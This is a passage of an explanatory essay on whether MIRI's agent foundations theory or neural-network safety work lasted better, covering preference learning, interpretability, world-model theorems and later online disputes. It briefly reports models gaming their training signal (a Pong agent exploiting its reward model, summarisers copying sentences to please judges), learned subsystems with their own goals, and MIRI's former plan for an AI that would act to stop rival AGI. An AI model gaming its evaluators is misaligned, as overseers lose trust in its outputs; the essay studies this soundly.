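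He estimated a roughly 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other approaches to do most of what the theory could. The main one was training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

Dewey did not say how his 20% divided between architectures. But for someone who thinks as he did, uncertainty about architecture is a reason to fund theory, and each success of deep learning weakens that reason.

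He also saw it as evidence against the theory that few AI researchers supported it and that several whose judgement he trusted did not. But he did not think a lack of supporters proved that work was poor, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about helping its theoretical work grow.

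Soares replied that Dewey's four steps were a decent summary, with some corrections. He expected most serious flaws to make a design fail outright or go wrong in ways its builders would notice. He worried instead about an early choice that looks small but makes a system extremely hard to align later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes in programs decades later. Soares also wrote that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle uncertainty about logic as well as about facts. This is the generality claim again, applied to one of MIRI's problems, but he used it to explain why understanding would help and did not mention ignorance about the paradigm.

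Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a much larger grant, of $3.75 million, in October 2017. By then, a machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably, although Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on the whole. Given the grant, lack of money does not explain why MIRI discontinued its machine-learning agenda.

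### The texts of autumn 2018

In October and November 2018, MIRI published three explanations of its research. In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky imagines a world with rockets but without calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at an institute very like MIRI, wants to know how to aim a rocket at the Moon. She studies a cannonball fired fast enough to circle a perfectly round, airless planet forever. Her visitor Alfonso objects that real rockets are not cannonballs and real planets have weather. Beth answers that if her colleagues cannot solve even the simple case, they do not yet understand what they are trying to do.

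This is the deconfusion rationale. Yudkowsky did not claim that Beth is unsure what kind of rocket people will build, but his comparison still assumes generality, because gravity affects every rocket in the same way, whatever its engine. Readers who accept the comparison have already accepted that intelligence has similarly general laws.

"Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, explains the theory itself. It contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game and, like AIXI, is clearly separate from his environment. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, made of the same material, and able to change herself. The paper divides her difficulties into four groups: making decisions, modelling the world, delegating to successors, and keeping her own parts from working against her.

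Their example for decision-making was an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what it would gain from each option and takes the option with the larger proven gain. Let $s$ be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. If the agent proves $s$, it takes the $5.
2. If it takes the $5, then $s$ is true. The first half is correct, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
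3. So the agent can show that if $s$ is provable, then $s$ is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, $s$ is then provable.

An agent that finds this proof first takes the smaller sum. Like the Löbian obstacle, this result depends on the agent acting on proofs. But the underlying question of how a system should reason about choices it will not make is more general.

Emmy's difficulty with models applies more widely. She is smaller than her world, so no hypothesis she can hold is exactly right. The same problem limits KWIK learning. The problem most relevant to neural networks is that her parts may have goals of their own. A process that searches for programs that do well at some task may find a program with its own goals. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced humans, who often use contraception. Training a network is also such a search. MIRI had made this one of its main topics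 only in 2017, so part of its theory was moving closer to machine learning even as it dropped the agenda named after machine learning.

Garrabrant and Demski ended by again giving the deconfusion rationale for their work. They thought that the basic concepts of agency were wrong, and that people who build powerful systems with wrong concepts would be in a bad position. They did not expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic, and they were usually not trying to connect each puzzle with a particular disaster. They presented the problems mainly as puzzles worth being curious about.

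In MIRI's update on its new research directions, Soares also made deconfusion central, meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He described three kinds of private work. The first was a search for entirely new foundations for optimization, meant to be transparent and easy to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The second was a search for parts of thinking that could be transparent without going back to old-fashioned logic-based programs. The third was running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into code.

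The search for an alternative to gradient descent put the design rationale into practice. In the inequality, $p$ is a fact about the future that researchers can only estimate, but Soares and his colleagues, who knew that $p$ was rising for neural networks, tried to lower it by inventing a better method.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, had questioned the belief behind all of this in September 2018, a few weeks before Yudkowsky published his dialogue. In "Realism about rationality", Ngo described a mindset he found common among people sympathetic to MIRI. They expected there to be a simple and powerful theory of intelligence in general, an ideal decision theory, and a correct degree of belief for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

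Ngo thought that intelligence was more like biological fitness than like momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, a short formula that holds for every object. Biologists can also define fitness briefly, for instance as the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. But what makes an organism fit depends on its body, its surroundings and its competitors, and no short formula covers both beetles and whales. Ngo did not accept AIXI as a counterexample, because a brute-force search through all programs explains intelligence about as well as particle physics explains biology.

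Fitness does have a general theory. In 1970 George Price showed that for any population, with $w$ for the number of an individual's offspring and $z$ for some trait such as beak length,

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

According to the Price equation, the average value of a trait in a population changes if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring, or if offspring differ systematically from their parents. The equation is exact and holds for every species, and it has helped biologists think clearly about selection. But they can't use it alone to work out whether a longer beak helps a particular finch survive. If intelligence is like fitness, theorists may still find results that are true of every architecture, but the builders of a particular AI system would need to study that system to learn much about it.

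Ngo's objection therefore weakens the generality claim most, because that claim needs theory that is both universal and useful. The case for deconfusion can still hold, since Price's equation cleared up confusions in biology. The design rationale may hold too, because engineers who choose their own machine can try to keep it simple enough for a theory to describe. Aeroplane designers, for example, could use a fixed wing and a separate engine, which made the aeroplane much easier to analyse than a flapping bird. A company that trains a large neural network does not have the same freedom to choose what the network learns.

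## 2017–2026: which research lasted

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so nobody has yet seen whether safety research on neural networks would still apply if AGI were built some other way. But a smaller change has already happened. In 2017 the most impressive systems learned to play games by trial and error. By 2022 they were language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Researchers who had studied safety in game-playing agents had to find out how much of their work was still useful.

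This gives some evidence about $c$, the share of specific work that survives a change of architecture, but probably overstates it because both kinds of system are neural networks. It is not evidence about whether MIRI's choice was reasonable in 2014.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, looked for a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write as a formula. The six researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Amodei and Legg. Their method repeats four steps:

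1. The agent plays a game or moves a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each moment a score that fits the person's choices.
4. The agent learns to maximize the predicted score.

The reward model treats a person's choice as partly random. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores it gives the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

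$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If one clip scores 2 points higher than another, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

With about 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a formula. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent beat ordinary training at a driving game but never got past the first level of another game, perhaps because short clips of it were hard to judge. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes exploited gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

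Other researchers then moved the method to language in stages. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had the agent imitate an expert before it learned from comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues changed a language model's style with only 5,000 comparisons. With 60,000, their model produced summaries that the human judges rated very highly, but it did so by copying whole sentences and may have been exploiting the judges' simple rules of thumb. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries.

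In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to general instructions. To make InstructGPT, they first trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

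| | Games and robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two short clips | Four to nine written answers |
| Where training starts | A network with random weights | GPT-3, after it has imitated human answers |
| How scores predict choices | The exponential rule above | The same rule |
| When people compare | Throughout training | Mostly before the reinforcement stage |
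| Protection against exploiting the reward model | New comparisons | A penalty for drifting from the starting model |

The central equation survived without any change, because it doesn't matter to the equation whether $R_1$ is the score of a clip or of a paragraph. The separate reward model also survived, as did the decision to ask people for comparisons instead of marks. The Pong problem survived too. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with it by scoring an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

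$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the new model is a hundred times more likely than the old one to give some answer, the answer loses about $4.6\beta$. This discourages the model from finding strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

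Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the prompt contained all the information needed for a task, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The largest model's two fine-tuning stages used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

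The method was still important in 2026. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, counts learning from human feedback among six landmarks on the way to modern language models. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, describes how DeepMind and Anthropic also adopted it, and how Anthropic later replaced much of the human judgement with AI judgement. The idea of training on comparisons again lasted, even though the source of the judgements changed.

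Preference learning is therefore a clear counterexample to the strong form of the obsolescence claim, at least for a change of this size. That the work lasted does not show that it will make AGI safe. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that improving existing systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Their models usually followed harmful instructions, and the sentences that models copied in 2019 show how a system can satisfy its judges without doing what they wanted. Ngo also doubts that the later work should count as safety research, because it did so much to make AI products useful.

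### Reading the inside of a network

Research on what happens inside networks changed more in the move to language. In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make one unit of an image network respond more strongly. The resulting picture showed what the unit responded to, such as an edge or a dog's head. By 2020, Olah and others had traced how units combine. For instance, a unit that detected cars took its input from units that detected windows and wheels, and it responded more strongly when the windows were at the top of the image and the wheels at the bottom.

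The pictures were no use for language models, because nobody can adjust a sentence a little at a time as they can a picture. But the broader hypothesis, that a network represents meaningful features and combines them in ways people can trace, applied equally well to text. So did a difficulty from the image work, which was that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tackled this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a very long list:

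$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is supposed to stand for one feature, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of such features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. In 2025 they traced how a later model writes rhyming couplets and found that it came up with possible rhymes before it began the second line. When they suppressed the planned word, the line changed.

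These tools remained limited. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Also in 2025, a DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and shifted its effort to other research. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's alignment research, calls the interpretability team's early work scientifically valuable and especially likes the work it did before adopting sparse autoencoders.

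The 2017 technique mostly lost its value when the field turned to language, but the hypothesis and the experience of testing it remained useful.

### Work that lost its use

Research on side effects did worse. In 2017 DeepMind published a set of tiny game worlds, the "AI Safety Gridworlds", for testing whether agents behave safely. In one of them the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for this in 2018. Let $S$ be the set of all states of the world, and let $R(s;x)$ measure how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from its present state $s$. If $b$ is the state the world would have been in had the agent done nothing, the penalty is

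$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

An agent that pushes the box into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so it receives a large penalty. The method suits a world with a few hundred states. A language model with access to someone's computer has no list of states to go through, and no obvious way to decide which of the countless lost possibilities matter. The problem remains, since such a model can permanently delete files, but companies deal with it mainly through training, permissions and monitoring, and the formula has had little influence on what they do.

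One success and one failure are too few to estimate the average. The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are a somewhat fairer sample, because Amodei, Olah and their colleagues chose them in 2016 without knowing what would succeed. Two of the problems, systems that exploit their reward and the difficulty of supervising work that people can't easily check, are central to language models. A third, behaviour in unfamiliar situations, is still just as relevant. Research on the other two, side effects and safe exploration, was closely tied to agents that learn by acting in a small world, and much less of it carried over. On this rough count, $c$ for the move to language models was well above zero and well below one. If it was around a half, putting theory first would never have been the better choice in the simple model of theory versus specific work, which assumes theory is worth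 0.5 under every architecture.

### A theorem about world-models

A theory can survive every change of architecture without being useful, so the generality claim needs a different test. In the most direct recent support for the claim, *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment accurately, whatever its architecture and training. They were answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks's old argument that an intelligent agent can respond to the world directly without building a model of it.

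The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent has at least two actions, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the door, then press the bell", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

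Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error is at most

$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a faulty switch turns on a lamp 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that probability from an agent that already knows it.

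1. The observer tells the agent to press the switch fifty times and gives it a choice of targets. Either the lamp should light at most $k$ times, or it should light more than $k$ times.
2. The agent must show which target it has chosen by its first action.
3. A competent agent chooses the likelier target. If $k$ is 10, it aims for more than 10. If $k$ is 20, it aims for at most 20.
4. The observer repeats this for every $k$. The agent changes its choice at 15, and 15 out of 50 is 30%.

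This goal has 101 steps, since each press and each result counts as one and the first action adds another. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07. The error bound is also small for a weak agent if its goals are long enough, because increasing $n$ can make up for any $\delta$ below 1. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on trained agents, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

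Rare events are an exception. If an action causes a disaster one time in a thousand, the same $n$ and $\delta$ allow an error of about 0.005, several times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing about the disaster. The theorem also fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Their choices show which action is more likely to work but put no useful limit on the probabilities.

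Some of the conditions are unrealistic for AI systems that work on real computers, because these systems cannot see everything, often choose at random between possible responses, and can take irreversible actions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the first two difficulties. For agents that act at random, he had to require that $\delta$ be less than a half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its target is always at least half as good as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Under his version of the theorem, the possible error in the lamp example rises from about 0.07 to about 0.11. He also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough. His environments are still finite, and every state must be reachable from every other.

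#### What the theorem gives an engineer

The word "contain" in the title is easy to misread. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour carries enough information to reconstruct the model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy them, though it has no separate part that anyone could point to as the model. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for learned simulators and systems that generate video.)

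The observer also has to express every goal in states she can already name. The programmers of Soares's diamond machine could not do that for diamond, so the theorem doesn't solve ontology identification. However, it does support premise 2, that capable systems have some things in common.

The proof by Richens and colleagues draws little on MIRI's theory. It uses standard mathematics from reinforcement learning and computer science, and it avoids the assumptions about rational preferences on which much of the older theory depended. The question it addresses is closer to agent foundations than its method is. In 2021 Wentworth had proposed looking for theorems about the internal structure that any successful agent must have. Cifuentes works at Dovetail Research, a small agent foundations group, so theorists in that tradition are now extending a result from an AI company.

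### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In 2014 nobody had a trained network with broad enough preferences to check against the conditions of expected-utility theory. Language models made the check possible, because researchers can simply ask them to choose. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. They gave each outcome a typical value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, so that the predicted chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ was

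$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the preferences ran in circles, no set of values would fit them well. The fit improved as models became more capable, and circular preferences became rarer. The fitted values were sometimes disturbing. In a finding that Ngo repeats, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value the lives of Nigerians at roughly twenty times those of Americans.

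This seems to support the generality claim, since nobody designed these models to maximize utility. But a forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no settled preference. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. The researchers asked each question in both orders so that this habit wouldn't favour either outcome, but a model that always picked the first option would then look perfectly indifferent even though it hadn't compared the outcomes. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied related tests of models' cultural values and found that the results changed a good deal with the format of the questions.

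Richens and colleagues state that current agents do not satisfy the classical assumptions of rational choice, citing a 2024 study by Narun Raman and others. Both findings can be right, because preferences can become more coherent without being coherent enough to meet the theorem's assumptions. It is also unclear whether a utility function fitted to a model's answers predicts what the model does when it acts on its own.

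This work is more closely linked to the older agenda than the work on world-models is. MIRI's researchers had long expected capable systems to behave more like expected-utility maximizers, though the mathematics came from economics and psychology. But even a perfect fit would only describe the model's behavior, without giving engineers the editable utility function that MIRI's proposals for the shutdown problem needed.

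### Why MIRI closed its theory team

MIRI stopped relying on theory before most of these results appeared. In December 2020 it announced that the private research it began in 2017 had largely failed and that it was looking for a new approach. That research included the search for a transparent alternative to the usual way of training networks, so this was a setback for the design rationale in particular. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

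In January 2024 MIRI published a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI still wanted to support some technical alignment research but had grown more doubtful that such work would "have time to bear fruit" unless governments slowed AI down. It ended its agent foundations team later that year.

MIRI said it stopped the work for lack of time, a reason that applied to technical alignment research in general. It did not say that the theory was irrelevant to neural networks, so it could have stopped without changing its mind about the theory's generality.

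The two reasons are hard to separate. The usefulness of a theory that needs decades to develop depends on when AGI arrives, although Soares and Fallenstein had claimed that theirs did not. Progress in deep learning had also shortened the time that MIRI thought it had, and this reduced the value of theory, $t$, even if the theory would have applied perfectly to neural networks.

### The argument without MIRI

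Others have continued the research and given new reasons for it. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that the nature of agents is "substrate-independent", meaning it does not depend on what they are made of. He therefore spends his time on theorems and sees no need for experiments. He argues that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that a really powerful agent would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He compares his work with the theory of computation, which mathematicians developed without checking it against each new kind of machine.

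Altair makes the generality claim without the obsolescence claim. He writes that other researchers can usefully experiment on existing models because they are asking different questions, and he regards agent foundations as one job among many. He doesn't argue that theory should come first. He also admits that researchers are not yet sure which substrate-independent thing they should study.

In a long reply to the essay, one reader pointed out that people can already study two kinds of partly agent-like systems, humans and current AI models. If the theory explains nothing about either, the reader argued, there is little reason to trust it about the first AGI. The reader also thought that computation might be unusually easy to formalize, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another participant replied that most experiments are forgotten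 too, and that armchair reasoning contributed a great deal to relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The first reader answered that the successful theories in physics became reliable only after experiments had corrected them.

Altair's own example partly supports the critic. Turing based his definition of computation on a close analysis of a working example, a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper. A researcher who followed his approach would probably study the agents that already exist.

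Some defenders of agent foundations are also concerned with what comes after the first AGI. Suppose people use interpretability to align a neural network, and the network then designs a successor that is a hand-written search program or a network trained by an entirely different rule. The existing interpretability tools would not work on the successor, but it would still have to be aligned with human values. One participant in an online discussion added that preventing this second transition by stopping progress would be as hard as stopping progress now.

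This makes the obsolescence claim compatible with the success of neural networks by placing the change of architecture later, when an AGI builds its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem of aligning a successor in their work on tiling agents. One reply is that an aligned AGI would be far better than people at solving this problem. MIRI's agenda had warned against delegating such work to a machine that people cannot yet trust, but they can delegate it if the first AGI really is aligned. The work they most need beforehand is therefore on aligning the first AGI.

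#### A science of neural networks

Supporters of a science of deep learning argue for making a few assumptions about future AI systems, since each one makes research easier but adds a way for it to become irrelevant. They think people who tune the latest language model assume too much, and that studying agents in general requires more assumptions to make progress. Assuming only that AGI will be a neural network seems safer than assuming that it will maximize expected utility, and this assumption lets researchers run experiments.

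One example is a hypothesis about how networks learn, which Eric Michaud and colleagues published in 2023 as "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling". They suggested that a network learns separate skills in order of usefulness. If the $k$-th skill reduces the average error by an amount proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then after the first $n$ skills the remaining error is roughly

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

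This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe when they train larger and larger networks. If the hypothesis is right, it also seems unlikely that a large network will suddenly discover a simple core of intelligence late in training, because it should have learned such a useful skill early.

Networks may not divide into neat skills, and the conclusion about sudden jumps needs another assumption, because a skill that rarely helps a network predict text could come late in training and still be very useful to an agent making plans. The hypothesis still shows what this kind of research can offer, since it applies to many networks, researchers can test it today, and if it is right, it bears on a question that MIRI cared about.

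Ngo proposes joining the two approaches. In *What just happened?* he says he is excited about using agent foundations to align neural networks that companies have built by ordinary methods. He thinks Christiano's idea of prosaic alignment obscured this option, because Christiano treated a deep understanding of intelligence mainly as something people might need to build a different AGI from scratch. Ngo points out that people could use such an understanding to align an AGI even if they built it without one, especially since they apply alignment techniques throughout the building process.

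Of the current arguments, this one depends least on uncertainty about architecture, because it assumes neural networks. It also does not rely on the design rationale, since nobody has to build an alternative. But it requires more of the theory, which has to connect with what training produces. Ngo had argued in 2018 that intelligence might be too messy for a simple general theory, so his interest counts in the theory's favour. He does not describe a technique that already connects the theory to trained networks.

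### Who still expects a new paradigm

The obsolescence claim would matter much more if AGI required a new paradigm, and Alexander names two well-known researchers who think it will. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

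The disagreement is narrower than in 2014, when logic-based programs and methods nobody had thought of were still serious candidates. If LeCun is right, a science of deep learning would keep most of its value, and learning from comparisons might well carry over, as it did from games to text. If Marcus is right, more of the present work could lose its value, but still only part of it.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm need not be far away. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which something that has lasted $a$ years has an even chance of lasting $a$ more. In the version he uses, the chance that it ends within $t$ years is

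$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was nine years old in 2026. The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the same chances apply to about five and sixteen years. These estimates are very rough, because the rule doesn't account for what researchers are working on and the answer depends on which advances one counts.

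The speed of adoption matters as much as the date. Alexander expects companies to keep enlarging language models for as long as that works, then to try several alternatives within a few months, using the enormous computing power they already have. If so, safety researchers would learn the architecture of AGI only shortly before it arrived, and would have to rely on existing methods general enough to apply to it.

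## 2022–2026: the dispute over why theory came first

By 2022 language models had made neural networks hard to ignore, and people who had followed MIRI for years began to argue about why its researchers had worked on something else. Some thought MIRI had wanted a theory that would apply to any kind of AI. Others thought it had wrongly bet against neural networks, had wanted the theory for its own AI, or had been too confused about intelligence to start with anything but theory. They argued mostly in online comments and from memory, at least seven years after the agenda and essay of 2014 and 2015, so their accounts need checking against what MIRI wrote at the time.

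### A lost bet

Jacob Cannell, who had asked about the scope of MIRI's theory in 2015, wrote around 2022 that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning "and lost on that bet just as heavily". A member of MIRI's staff, apparently Rob Bensinger, answered that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways". First, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be important. He had expected milestones such as mastering Go to be reached by methods that were neither neural networks nor old-fashioned logic programs. Second, MIRI had judged that people could not align deep learning as it stood, so it had tried to invent something easier to align. It had expected to fail, but thought the possible benefit justified the attempt.

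Bensinger then said he did not think MIRI had lost its bet that deep networks would be too opaque to align. MIRI was as pessimistic about this as ever. He asked Cannell how people could get a very good outcome if the first AGI came from the machine-learning methods of 2021.

Bensinger agreed that MIRI had bet and lost. If MIRI had chosen its theory to be useful under every architecture, he could have replied that it had not bet on any of them. He may have been thinking mainly of the private research MIRI began in 2017, which included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, so his reply is weaker evidence about the 2014 agenda. But Cannell's charge covered MIRI's whole history, and Bensinger did not limit his answer to the later years.

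The main disagreement was about what people could do with a neural network. Cannell thought that a trained agent's important properties depend more on its data and training environment than on its architecture. He argued that an AGI trained only on Atari games would be harmless, while one trained on the whole internet might not be. Researchers could therefore test agents in closed simulations. They might also work out how the human brain produces empathy and build the same mechanism into a network.

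Bensinger granted that with enough time people could solve almost any practical problem in computer science, including the alignment of deep networks, but he doubted they would have enough. He expected that once AGI existed, they would have a few years at most to make a limited AGI safe enough to use, and to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world with their own AGI.

For Bensinger, then, "not alignable" meant "not alignable in time", and $p$, the chance that AGI will be a neural network, does not settle the matter. Let $q$ be the chance that a search for a more alignable kind of AI succeeds in time, and $r$ the chance that the same effort makes neural networks safe in time. If the two successes would be equally valuable, the search is the better choice whenever

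$$q > r$$

Someone who puts $q$ at 2% and $r$ at 1% should choose the search while expecting it to fail, which is roughly how Bensinger described MIRI's decision. Cannell thought $r$ was much higher. He also wrote that a preference for safer paradigms was no defence "if no other paradigms ever had a chance", which puts $q$ at about zero. The success of deep learning lowered $q$ because anyone looking for an alternative had less time to find it, but it did not directly show whether networks could be made safe.

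Near the end of the exchange, Cannell guessed at the reasons for Bensinger's view. Bensinger might think that aligning networks by Cannell's method would take far longer than building AGI from them, or that the method would work but be irrelevant because some other kind of AGI would come first. Bensinger replied, "Sounds right, yeah!" The second guess is the obsolescence claim, so someone at MIRI may still have believed it in 2022, but the reply doesn't show which guess Bensinger accepted.

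Yudkowsky acknowledged part of the failed forecast on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023, when he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us" and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. A commenter replying to Cannell took this as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks would not work. Another participant, who had followed deep learning more closely than most, objected that Yudkowsky had always believed networks could work some day and would be unsafe when they did.

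The podcast fits the objection better, because the forecast Yudkowsky gave up was about stacking more layers of transformers, not about neural networks in general. But his belief that some network might eventually work is a weak defense of MIRI's priorities, because those priorities depended on the chance that the methods then in use would lead to AGI, and he had put that chance too low.

### "Neural nets or anything else"

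Cannell returned to the subject in 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had in practice bet against neural networks by hiring people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy at MIRI while ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning. A defender of MIRI replied that Cannell had misunderstood the job. The researchers, the defender said, were asking what people would want from an AI if somebody could build one, and what would stop them from getting it, rather than how to build it. This approach "doesn't make any assumptions of how the AI would be built", the defender wrote.

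That is the generality claim without qualifications, and it goes further than MIRI's own texts. Soares excluded copies of human brains from the claim in 2015, and by 2016 MIRI called its theory only "more agnostic" than its machine learning agenda about how people would develop AI. The 2014 agenda included a search for an alignable agent architecture, which is a question about how to build an AI. Some of the mathematics, such as the work on tiling agents that act only on proofs, also made assumptions about design.

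The defender cited Yudkowsky's comment, of uncertain date, on why the tiling work began with logic, and the 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". Both explain how theorists can make progress on something that confuses them, but neither claims that the results will apply to trained networks, so they are evidence for the deconfusion rationale. Soares's essay of July 2015 would have supported the defender's claim much better.

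Cannell largely conceded that MIRI had chosen its path "to try and be more generic than any viable route to AGI", though he thought it had missed an opportunity to study neural networks and the neuroscience of human values. He had always given MIRI a very small chance of success, but he considered its work a reasonable bet for at least one team, in case people like him "were all wrong about this DL thing".

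Cannell's testimony is useful because he was MIRI's opponent and had argued with Soares about the scope of the theory in 2015, but it is still an outsider's impression, and he cited no document for it. His concession also contains two different valuations of the theory. A generic theory is useful whichever architecture wins, but a bet in case the supporters of neural networks are wrong is useful only if they are wrong. Suppose the theory is worth 0.5 when it is useful and $p$ is 0.8. The expected value is then 0.5 for the generic theory and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for the bet. Either might justify one small team, but the lower figure could hardly justify putting theory first across the whole field.

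Cannell's evidence about hiring does little to settle the dispute, because MIRI would have wanted mathematicians whether it was looking for a general theory, designing its own AI or trying to clarify basic concepts. MIRI did little work on neural networks before 2016, which fits his account, but that year it assigned half its research team to a machine learning agenda. An organisation that had simply dismissed neural networks would not have done this.

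### The plan to build an AI

Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory and a critic of MIRI's strategy since 2004, gave a different explanation. His *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* describes MIRI's plan around 2013 as building a "world-altering" Friendly AI. He originally wrote that the AI was meant "to take over the world" but changed the wording after readers objected.

The supporting passage he added, from 2013, says that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI until 2017, found it for him. Wei Dai remarked that everyone on the forum had known about the plan twelve years earlier, but that people now needed hard-to-find evidence to show it had existed.

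The evidence for how long the plan lasted is mostly people's memories. One participant believed MIRI had deliberately switched plans around 2016, but wasn't confident of the date. Before the switch, MIRI wanted an AI that would run the future according to what humanity would want on reflection. Afterwards it wanted a much more limited AI that would accept correction and stabilise the world while people solved the remaining problems.

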